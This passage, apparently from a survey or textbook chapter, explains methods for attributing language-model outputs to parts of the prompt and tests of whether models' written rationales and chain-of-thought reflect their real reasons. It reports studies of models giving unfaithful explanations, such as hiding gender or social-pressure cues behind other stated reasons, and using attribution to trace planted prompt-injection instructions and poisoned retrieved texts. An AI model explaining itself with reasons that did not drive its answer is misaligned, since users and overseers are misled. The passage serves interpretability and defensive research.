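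Additive methods also tend to work better with larger units, because many of the strongest dependencies, such as the one between "not" and a verb, lie within a sentence. This may partly explain why additive models fitted so badly in one of Delaunay's word-level tests, which used yes/no questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The median share of variance the models explained was 3% for probabilities and 33% for log-odds. However, larger units give less detail. If a 100-word passage contains one sentence that favours the answer and another that counts against it, the passage's score shows only their net effect.

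### How unstable a small sample is

A text of $n$ units has $2^n$ subsets, or about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98 sentences, so any practical method can test only a tiny fraction of them.

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023), Yang, Yin and colleagues measured how much the choice of sample matters. They explained BERT classifiers on 500 texts from each of two datasets using KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random subsets by regression. They repeated each explanation with five random seeds. The classifier gives the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from which subsets KernelSHAP drew. The table shows the results for restaurant reviews.

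| Subsets per text | Rank correlation between runs | Overlap in the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 |

With 200 subsets, two explanations of the same prediction typically shared only one of their five most important words. Stability fell markedly even in texts of 20 tokens. Yang, Yin and colleagues suggest that a few words or phrases often decide a label, and that a small sample may miss the combinations that reveal their effect. Sampling random orders of the tokens was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.84 from 25 orders, but it took even longer than sampling 8,000 subsets.

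To solve this, they computed reliable scores for thousands of training texts, then trained a second model to predict the scores directly. The second model is about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 subsets, but it requires a new training set for every classifier.

Free-form answers multiply the computation an explanation needs. If each of 2,000 altered prompts needs 32 runs to average out sampling noise, one explanation takes 64,000 answers. Writing out reasoning also makes each answer slower. In Delaunay's tests, a full explanation with 512 subsets took 13 to 54 seconds on the faster decision models. A 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned before answering took about 19 to 29 seconds for a single answer, so 512 answers in sequence would take at least two and a half hours.

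### C-LIME and coarse-to-fine search

MExGen, the framework from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, reduces the computation needed to explain answers and summaries in two ways. First, its version of LIME, called C-LIME, uses a set number of altered prompts per unit of text, such as five or ten, whereas standard LIME uses thousands regardless of length. Second, MExGen splits only the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words. To choose them, it rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1 and takes the units that are above a threshold and among the $k$ highest.

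If a text has 20 sentences of 15 words each, scoring all 300 words with five altered prompts per word takes 1,500 runs. Scoring the sentences first takes 100 runs. Splitting the three highest-scoring sentences into words then leaves 45 words and 17 sentences to score, which takes another 310 runs, for a total of 410.

With the same units and number of runs, C-LIME identified influential parts of news articles clearly better than Captum's LIME did. But C-LIME removes only a few units at a time, so it can miss sentences that support the same answer. If any one of three sentences is enough to support the answer and C-LIME never removes more than two, the answer never changes and all three score zero. The search then never splits them into smaller units.

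Such redundancy may have been uncommon in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' data, since plain occlusion did nearly as well as the better methods in their deletion tests. On one set of summaries, it scored 13.1, compared with 13.6 for C-LIME and 13.8 for the Shapley variant.

### ContextCite's short list of sentences

ContextCite takes the opposite approach to sampling and removes about half of the sentences each time. It keeps the model's original statement fixed and works as follows:

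1. Create random versions of the supplied text by keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. Compute the probability $p_i$ of the original statement under each version $i$.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and therefore suit a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model with a penalty on the size of its weights, and use the weights as attribution scores.

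The fit, known as LASSO, minimises

$$\sum_i\Big(\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - b - \sum_j w_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 if version $i$ keeps sentence $j$ and 0 otherwise. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. Without it, 32 versions could not determine the weights of 98 sentences, because there would be far more unknowns than measurements. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which uses the same procedure with $\lambda = 0.01$, explains that it works because a model often relies on only a few sources for a given passage.

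Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this with Llama-3-8B summarising texts and answering questions. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two, and usually found few such sentences even in long texts. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two of 98 sentences accounted for most of the response. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, so the linear model described the behaviour well when fitted to only 32 runs.

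They then used Llama and Phi-3-mini to compare ContextCite with occlusion, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. With 32 altered versions of each prompt, ContextCite consistently matched or outperformed the other methods, both at finding the sentences whose removal made a statement less probable and at predicting the effect of removing random sets of sentences. Attention weights came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

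When an attacker had hidden an instruction in the text, ContextCite gave that instruction the highest influence score more than 95% of the time. Giving the model only the highest-scoring sentences improved its answers to questions.

Removing a random half of the prompt's sentences in each version works when there is a small amount of redundancy. If two sentences repeat each other, both are missing from about 8 of 32 versions. If five sentences repeat each other, all five are missing from only about 1 of 32, which is too few to measure their effect.

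### TracLLM's search through long texts

Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM for texts with hundreds of passages, mainly to find the ones that an attacker has planted. It looks for a chosen number $K$ of influential passages:

1. Divide the text into halves, quarters and so on until there are more than $K$ groups.
2. Estimate a Shapley value for each group by adding the groups in several random orders.
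3. Keep the $K$ groups with the highest values and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and repeat until every group is a single passage.

With 200 passages, $K = 5$ and 20 random orders, this takes about 1,160 runs, compared with 4,000 for estimating the value of every passage directly.

TracLLM also averages only a passage's largest contributions, for example the top 20%. An ordinary average would dilute the score of a passage that completes a chain of reasoning, because such a passage contributes a lot only when the other links are present. In the example with two chatbots, every unit would then score 1, which makes influential units easier to find but still doesn't show whether either unit is enough or both are needed. The scores also no longer add up to the total change. And if answers vary randomly, the largest contributions are partly due to chance. For an irrelevant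 passage whose contributions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top fifth would average about 0.14.

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM with Llama-3.1-8B on two kinds of attack. In the first, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into a long document. In the second, they added five false texts per question to a database from which the system retrieved 50 texts. Precision is the share of reported passages that the attacker had planted.

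| Method | Planted instructions, precision | Time (s) | False texts, precision | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |
| One text at a time | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |

The figures for instructions come from questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and those for false texts come from general-knowledge questions. Occlusion fails because removing one copy of the attack leaves four others in place. TracLLM is the most accurate, but testing one text at a time is almost as accurate and 70 to 100 times faster. The small difference in accuracy is expected, because each planted text can produce the wrong answer alone. These attacks are therefore a poor test of TracLLM's main advantage over the faster method, which is finding passages that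 work only in combination.

Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM finds all the responsible passages if any one of them is enough to produce the output or if all of them are necessary, provided $K$ is at least the number of such passages. The proof does not cover mixtures of the two cases, such as an output that requires one instruction and either of two facts.

### When a short additive list is enough

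ContextCite found single attacks more than 95% of the time in its own tests, but its precision was 0.72 against five copies of an attack, even with 500 altered versions. The two tests used different attacks and texts, so redundancy is a likely cause of the gap but may not explain all of it. A short additive list is most reliable when a statement depends on a few sentences that neither repeat nor modify one another, as in the Antarctica example. A typical case is finding the source of a date in a news article.

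An analyst can test this for a given answer by setting aside some of the altered prompts, fitting the linear model to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the actual scores. If the predictions are poor, or if two high-scoring sentences seem to give the same information, the analyst can use the four-run test to check whether either sentence would have been enough on its own. For the warfarin prompt, the user could learn from that test whether her grandmother's age and medicine are two separate reasons to avoid ibuprofen or a single reason that requires both.

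## Testing explanations that the model writes itself

A user who wants to know why the chatbot said no could ask it. Suppose it answers, "No, because she takes warfarin." Finding the words in the prompt that led to this reason does not show what led to the "No", as these invented figures illustrate.

| Facts in the prompt | Answers that begin with "No" | Answers that mention warfarin |
|---|---|---|
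| Age and warfarin | 95% | 90% |
| Age only | 93% | 0% |
| Warfarin only | 35% | 90% |
| Neither | 30% | 0% |

Removing warfarin from the full prompt lowers the share of answers that mention it by 90 points, so the word "warfarin" did produce the sentence about warfarin. But removing it lowers the share of "No" answers by only 2 points, while removing her age lowers that share by 60. This chatbot bases its answer on her age and then writes the more familiar reason. Warnings against combining warfarin with ibuprofen are common in medical text, so "because she takes warfarin" is a likely continuation whatever produced the "No".

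Warfarin adds only 5 points even when the prompt doesn't mention her age, so the rationale is wrong about the reason for the verdict. If either fact alone were enough for a "No", the rationale would name a real, though incomplete, reason, but the rows with only one fact rule this out.

Checking one sentence about two facts takes only four versions of the prompt. To check thousands of rationales, researchers usually introduce an influence deliberately and test whether the model reports it. In nearly all of these experiments, the model chooses from a few fixed answers, so the results are about classification, even though the rationales are free text.

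### Inserting a word and looking for it in the rationale

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted words into a model's input until its answer changed. They counted the model's explanation for the new answer as unfaithful if it did not mention the inserted words.

In one example, the model had to judge whether "A tall person in a suit" follows from a description of a man in a black suit. It answered "neutral". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed its answer to "contradiction", but its explanation was about height: "A man is not a tall person."

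The researchers tested several versions of T5-base, a small language model, on three tasks. They inserted text proposed by a second model, as well as random adjectives and adverbs. Together, these insertions exposed unfaithful rationales for up to 37% of inputs when the model compared sentences, 52% when it picked out the sentence that defied common sense, and 59% when it answered common-sense questions. Models that wrote the rationale before the answer did no better overall than those that wrote it afterwards.

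An input counts toward these percentages if any one of many insertions succeeds, so the percentages don't estimate how often rationales are unfaithful. Atanasova and colleagues note that trying more insertions could raise the figures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that the test also provides no information about inputs whose answer never changes.

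A faithful rationale can fail this test if it paraphrases the inserted word. Suppose the analyst inserts "reportedly" before "takes warfarin", and the chatbot changes its answer to "Check with her pharmacist first, because her medicines are uncertain." The rationale fairly describes the effect of "reportedly" but does not contain the word, so the string matching used in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) would count it as unfaithful. Atanasova and colleagues read 800 rationales by hand and found no paraphrases of the insertions, but those rationales came from a small T5 model, and the finding may not hold for a modern chatbot.

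An insertion can also make the model focus on a different part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the rationale should still mention the insertion, because the answer changed when they added it. They expect such shifts to be rare and did not measure them.

### Whether larger effects get more mentions

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) raise two objections to the insertion test in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. A model could pass every time by repeating its whole input as the rationale. The test also counts a change in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% if it alters the preferred answer, but ignores a change from 1% to 49%.

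They therefore measure how far each insertion moves the probabilities of the possible answers, using the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac12\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|$$

Here $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the probabilities of answer $k$ before and after the insertion. In one example, the model reads about a carriage with four horses and judges the statement "The horses are scrawny." Describing the horses as "joyous" lowered the probability of "neutral" from 75% to 5% and raised that of "contradiction" from 24% to 94%, a distance of 0.70. The model explained that the horses "are joyous, so they are not scrawny". This reasoning is poor, but it does mention the word that changed the prediction.

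The final score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the rationale mentions the inserted word. A model can no longer score well by repeating the whole input, because a good score requires leaving out words that had little effect. The results below are for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which gave its answer before its rationale.

| Task | Unfaithful by the insertion test | Correlation between effect and mention |
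|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences | 29% | 0.41 |
| Common-sense questions | 24% | 0.08 |
| Finding the sentence that defies common sense | 70% | 0.17 |

The rationales for the common-sense questions did best on the insertion test and worst on the correlation. They tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned unimportant words as well as important ones. Siegel and colleagues still matched words rather than meanings, so an illogical rationale can score well if it contains the right words.

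### Changing a fact instead of a word

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues change whole concepts, such as a job applicant's gender, which are usually more relevant to users than random adjectives. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 runs and cited age, skills and character. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs. None of the rationales mentioned gender.

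Their method has five steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question.
2. It rewrites the question to change or remove one concept at a time.
3. The model under study answers each version 50 times.
4. The analyst estimates each concept's effect from the change in the distribution of answers, measured by KL divergence, and records how often the rationales present that concept as an influence.
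5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and these mention rates.

An estimate from 50 answers is noisy, so a statistical model combines it with information from similar concepts in other questions. A single changed answer therefore affects the result much less than in the insertion test.

Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 medical exam questions. One was about a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

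| Concept | Effect on the answer | Rationales that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

These rationales would mislead a doctor about what caused the answer. The average scores for the medical questions were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. Their 90% intervals overlap heavily (Claude's runs from 0.01 to 0.59), so the experiment doesn't establish which model was most faithful.

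In another set of questions, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o whether a rich man or a low-income man was incompetent, given only that one had asked for help and the other had checked an oven. Both models nearly always answered that they could not tell, and cited the ambiguity of the question. But when the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth, an influence few people would have thought to look for, had apparently triggered the models' safety training.

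The method changes one concept at a time. Like occlusion, it misses facts that are each enough on their own to produce the answer, so a rationale that correctly names one of them looks unfaithful. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several related concepts together.

### Planting a cue in the prompt

Turpin and colleagues (2023) devised a test for models that reason before they answer. Parcalabescu and Frank describe it in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). The analyst adds a cue that favours one option, such as a suggested answer or a series of worked examples in which the answer is always A. If the model switches to that option without mentioning the cue in its reasoning, the reasoning counts as unfaithful.

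In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) repeated the test on three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used three cues: a Stanford professor's opinion, a tag in the question's metadata, and black squares beside the favoured option. For every combination of model, task and cue, the reasoning did not mention the cue in at least 80% of the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer.

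*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that newer models that learned to reason at length mention cues much more often than other models do. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models and found that their reasoning acknowledged the cue in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. The models least often acknowledged cues that exerted social pressure, such as a user's opinion.

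The results also depend on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue in 74.8% of cases, compared with 39% in earlier work by Chen and colleagues. *Lie to Me* attributes the gap to differences in the cues, the model version and the rules for what counts as an acknowledgement. A percentage for the faithfulness of DeepSeek-R1 is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test.

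Users who see only a model's final answer may not learn what influenced it. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A chatbot might reason, "The user's sister says ibuprofen is fine, so I'll go with that", but tell the user only that a short course is usually safe.

A model can also mention a cue without saying that the cue decided its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) therefore counts only reasoning that states a decision to tailor the answer to a preference. How often models stated this depended on where the preference appeared in the prompt and how directly it was worded. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models made such statements more often when made to reason for longer, but these differences remained.

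### Whether an omission makes a rationale unfaithful

Some explanations are right to omit the cue because it did not affect the answer. Suppose a model chooses option B in 20% of runs without a cue and in 30% of runs with one. In 100 runs with the cue, about 20 of the 30 "B" answers would probably have occurred anyway, but the test can still count the reasoning in those runs as unfaithful if it omits the cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue more generally that a single run cannot be definitive evidence of faithfulness when both the answer and the explanation vary.

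Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model may not recognise the cue, in which case it cannot report it. This is a fair defence of the model's honesty, but a pattern that the model follows without recognising it still affects the advice the user receives.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a rationale that leaves something out may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text cannot include everything that influenced the answer. As evidence, they applied two other tests to reasoning that had failed the cue test. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In the other, they retrained the model to unlearn individual reasoning steps. The same reasoning often counted as faithful under these tests, in more than half of cases for some combinations of model and cue.

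That result is weaker than it sounds because the other tests check something different. Suppose the sister's opinion leads the chatbot to write an argument for ibuprofen, and the argument leads it to answer "Yes". Deleting the argument changes the answer, so the argument mattered, but it doesn't mention the sister's opinion that led to it. Like Macar and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that a cue can influence an answer through reasoning that never mentions the cue.

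They also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the cue:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that gave the suggested answer, and $c$ is the number of those that mentioned the cue. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the figure approached 90% at $k=16$ for a small Gemma model but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. Taking more samples hardly raised it when the cue was the metadata tag or the black squares.

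Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increase as a sign of incompleteness. But even if only 10% of responses mention the cue, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent responses is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. A user normally reads only one response, which in this example would omit the cue 90% of the time. Sampling several rationales can help discover influences, but it doesn't make the one the user received more informative.

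### Editing or cutting short the written reasoning

The tests so far alter the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning instead and checked whether the final answer followed. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks, and made four kinds of change:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately.
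- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning and had the model write the rest again.
- They replaced all the reasoning with rows of dots.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

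The effect of the reasoning varied greatly between tasks. On algebra problems, the model's answers with and without the complete reasoning differed in more than 60% of cases. On three sets of school science questions, they differed in less than 10% of cases. Rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made little difference. This suggests that the benefit came from the content of the reasoning, not from extra computation or a hidden code in the wording. Larger models relied less on their reasoning in most tasks.

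*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) finds similar variation in newer models by measuring how often removing a reasoning step changes the answer. On simple artificial tasks, this rate was highest for most of the models when the evidence conflicted, as in a review that praises the story and criticises the acting. In those cases, it was 35% for Claude Opus, 30% for GPT-OSS-120B and 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-OSS also reached 43% on multi-step arithmetic.

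MiniMax-M2.5 had a rate of at least 66% on every task and 100% on reviews with a single clue. It got no answers right when it had to answer without reasoning. Guessing would normally get some right, so the model may be unable to give a usable answer without writing reasoning first. A high rate shows that the model depends on the text it writes, but not that the text contains the model's actual reasons.

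An answer that stays the same is equally hard to interpret. The mention of warfarin in the prompt may determine the chatbot's answer, "No," before it writes, "She takes warfarin, so ibuprofen is risky." That sentence correctly gives the reason for the answer, but deleting it changes nothing because the prompt still mentions warfarin. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the decision can be faithful, though they see less reason to trust it. The answer may also stay the same when a mistake is planted in the explanation, because a good model can detect the mistake and disregard it.

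### How strong an edit has to be

Many edits to reasoning are too minor to justify a new answer. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) rates each edit from 0 to 3. The table uses invented examples to apply this scale to the warfarin question.

| Strength | Definition | Edit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect on the reasoning | "takes warfarin" becomes "is on warfarin" |
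| 1 | Might affect the reasoning, but the answer keeps its support | "is 82" becomes "is 74" |
| 2 | Weakens or removes support for the answer | "takes warfarin" becomes "used to take warfarin" |
| 3 | Clearly supports a different answer | Adds "Her doctor has approved ibuprofen" |

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, assigned the ratings. Its ratings correlated at about 0.89 with a human annotator's on 96 edits to questions and 96 edits to reasoning. The distance between text embeddings was almost uncorrelated with the human ratings, because a large change in meaning can be irrelevant to the question.

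Le and colleagues then rated an existing collection of edits, each of which put a mistake into one reasoning step. More than half were weak (strength 0 or 1), and for most models less than 10% were strong. Researchers who expected every edit to change the answer would often have counted a sensible response as a failure.

With the ratings, researchers can check separately whether strong edits change the answer and whether negligible edits leave it unchanged. Le and colleagues tested four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. On one set of science questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its answer after 84% of strong edits to the question but only 29% of strong edits to its reasoning. Each edit to the reasoning changed only one step, so the other steps may still have supported the original answer.

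Negligible edits to the question often changed more than 20% of answers, whereas negligible edits to the reasoning changed very few. This is a serious problem for tests that insert words into the question. If harmless rewording changes this many answers, many insertions will appear to matter only because the model is sensitive to wording. The test then counts the rationale as unfaithful for omitting the inserted word, even though there was no good reason to mention it.

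Le and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare models only on the same kind of edit. Their ratings also rely on a judge's view of which edits should matter. The judge may rate an edit as strong because it removes the warfarin, but if the chatbot actually bases its answer on the grandmother's age, the answer will stay the same. That result reflects how the model answers rather than a flaw in the edit.

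### Comparing attributions for the answer and the rationale

CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank developed, doesn't require a specially written edit. It computes Shapley values for the answer and for the rationale and checks whether both draw on the same parts of the prompt. For each output token, the method divides the Shapley value $\phi_j$ of each input token by the total size of all the values. It then averages these shares over the tokens of the answer, or of the rationale:

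$$c_j = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i|\phi_i^t|}, \qquad \text{CC-SHAP} = \cos\big(c^{\text{answer}},\,c^{\text{rationale}}\big)$$

$T$ is the number of output tokens. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the answer and the rationale use the prompt in the same proportions.

Suppose that the age receives 60% of the attribution for the "No", "warfarin" 10% and "ibuprofen" 30%, while the shares for the rationale are 10%, 60% and 30%. The score is then 0.21/0.46, or about 0.46. If the "No" had the same shares as the rationale, the score would be 1.

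Parcalabescu and Frank computed CC-SHAP for 11 language models on five tasks. Chat models usually scored higher than their base versions. When asked to compare sentences and then explain its answer, the Mistral chat model scored 0.18, while the base model scored −0.08. Both scores are close to zero, and there is no agreed threshold for calling an explanation faithful.

CC-SHAP has the same weaknesses as the Shapley values it compares, including their dependence on how the analyst hides tokens. For a prompt of 20 tokens, it samples only 41 combinations of tokens, and KernelSHAP's rankings were very unstable with samples of about that size. CC-SHAP varied little when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the measurement, but they reported averages over 100 examples, which can be stable even if the scores for individual examples are not.

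"Warfarin" may also get a large share only because the rationale repeats the word. And CC-SHAP does not test whether the rationale is true, so a false one can score well. For example, if the chatbot bases its answer on the grandmother's age and then writes, "Her age of 82 played no part in this", the answer and the rationale both depend heavily on "82".

### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. A faithful explanation describes the process inside the model that produced the answer, but the tests compare only inputs and outputs. They therefore measure self-consistency, which is whether the model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because separate internal processes could produce answers and explanations that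 happen to agree.

They support this argument by running eight tests on the same models. On one task, between 1% and 65% of the rationales from the basic 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model passed, depending on the test. GPT-2, which hardly responds to edits, scored 100% on that task in tests where the answer must stay the same, such as the planted cue, and 0% in tests where it must change, such as cutting the reasoning short.

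Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing an input changes the output, the model's real reasoning process depends on that input. A rationale may or may not include this dependence. They add that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee an accurate account of its reasoning either. They cite a method for detecting a model's knowledge from its internal activity, which often picked up unrelated features instead.

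Both sides are right about different claims. If many repeated runs show that removing the warfarin has no effect, with or without the age in the prompt, then "because she takes warfarin" is false, and we can tell without looking inside the model. If removing it does change the answer, then the warfarin influenced the answer, but the rest of the rationale, such as a claim about how the two drugs interact, may have played no part. The disagreement between the tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can report a cue without depending on its written reasoning, or the reverse.

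A more practical limit is that free-form explanations are rarely precise enough to check. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested structured explanations, such as lists of important words, against the model's own later answers. The results depended heavily on the model and the task. The paper concludes that there is no reason to trust free-form explanations more, because these checks can't evaluate them.

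### Whether a rationale helps to predict other answers

Another approach is to test whether the rationale helps a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. If the chatbot says that it advised against ibuprofen because of the warfarin, a reader should expect "No" for a 40-year-old who takes warfarin and perhaps "Yes" for an 82-year-old who takes no medicines. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability and finds that it does not correlate with plausibility. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

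*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes/no questions, for example about whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

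$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, the score is 0.08/0.30, or about 27%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. They helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have access to some information about their own behaviour that an outside observer lacks.

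Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

The changed questions came from real datasets and differed from the originals in at most two features. This avoids the odd sentences that random insertions produce, but features in real data often occur together. If older patients in a dataset usually take warfarin, a rationale that names the drug can help predict answers that depend on age. Good predictions therefore help someone who will see similar cases, but they do not show that each stated reason is the real one.

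### Predicting free-form answers

A reader can predict "yes" or "no", but nobody can predict the exact wording of a paragraph. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore score the separate pieces of information that an explanation leads a reader to expect. If $e$ is the set of expected pieces and $o$ the new answer, then

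$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of pieces in } e \text{ that appear in } o}{\text{number of pieces in } e}$$

Suppose the chatbot explains that it advises people who take blood thinners against ibuprofen and recommends paracetamol instead. The next user asks about a grandfather who takes a different blood thinner and has toothache. If the chatbot advises against ibuprofen but recommends only a visit to the dentist, the explanation's precision is one half, because it correctly predicted one of the two pieces of advice.

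Limpijankit and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo summarise news articles and answer medical questions. The model gave its explanation either before or after its answer, and human annotators scored the results. Generality measures how much the questions covered by an explanation differ from one another.

| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the answer | 0.52 | 0.81 |
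| News summaries | After the answer | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Before the answer | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | After the answer | 0.26 | 0.59 |

A larger automatic evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 gave similar results, with precision of 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and 0.46 to 0.66 for medical suggestions.

The medical answers were harder to score as well as harder to predict. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the summary explanations into pieces correctly, but only 57% of the medical ones. In one case, it listed a possible cause, heat-induced asthma, as a symptom the patient had reported. Only 52 of the 90 changed medical questions contained everything the explanation relied on, so the others could not serve as tests.

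Small details can also change medical advice for good reasons. In an example from Limpijankit and colleagues, a model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly. If the person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it. The model's explanation of its first answer could be faithful and still lead a reader to predict the second answer incorrectly.

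The high scores for summaries are not clear evidence of faithfulness either. The instructions required general explanations, such as a statement that the summary should include the main event. Almost any summary does, so a reader could have predicted this without the explanation. Precision does not correct for such guesses, whereas the score for yes/no questions subtracts what the predictors could already guess. Precision also does not account for anything that the new answer adds. It would still be 1 if a chatbot advised against ibuprofen and recommended paracetamol, as expected, but then added that one ibuprofen tablet would do no harm.

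## How attributions are checked, and why the checks can mislead

One method might rank "takes warfarin" as the most important detail in the prompt, while another ranks "is 82" first. To tell which is right, an analyst would already need to know how much each detail influenced the chatbot, which is what the methods are meant to measure. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, therefore call judging the correctness of an explanation "fundamentally ill-posed".

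Researchers usually check an attribution indirectly, by removing the units it ranks highest and measuring how much the model's output changes. If the ranking is good, the output should change quickly as units are removed.

### Perturbation curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Suppose the units are "takes warfarin", "is 82" and "for a sore knee", and the chatbot has the following invented probabilities of beginning its answer with "No".

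| Details kept | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|
| Warfarin, age, knee | 0.80 |
| Warfarin, age | 0.78 |
| Warfarin, knee | 0.72 |
| Age, knee | 0.40 |
| Warfarin | 0.70 |
| Age | 0.38 |
| Knee | 0.30 |
| None | 0.28 |

Occlusion gives the warfarin a score of 0.40, the age 0.08 and the knee 0.02. If the analyst removes the details in that order, the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.40, then 0.30, then 0.28. These values form a perturbation curve when plotted against the number of details removed.

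Two measures summarise such curves. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the score as the highest-ranked units disappear. Sufficiency is the average gap that remains as the analyst adds units to an empty prompt, starting with the highest-ranked. For a prompt $x$ with $L$ units, Zhou and Shah write them as

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x)-f(x_{\text{without top } l})\big], \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x)-f(x_{\text{only top } l})\big]$$

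For the occlusion ranking,

$$\kappa = \frac{0+0.40+0.50+0.52}{4} = 0.355, \qquad \sigma = \frac{0.52+0.10+0.02+0}{4} = 0.16$$

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The reverse ranking, which puts the knee first and the warfarin last, has a comprehensiveness of 0.16 and a sufficiency of 0.355, so the occlusion ranking correctly scores better on both measures here.

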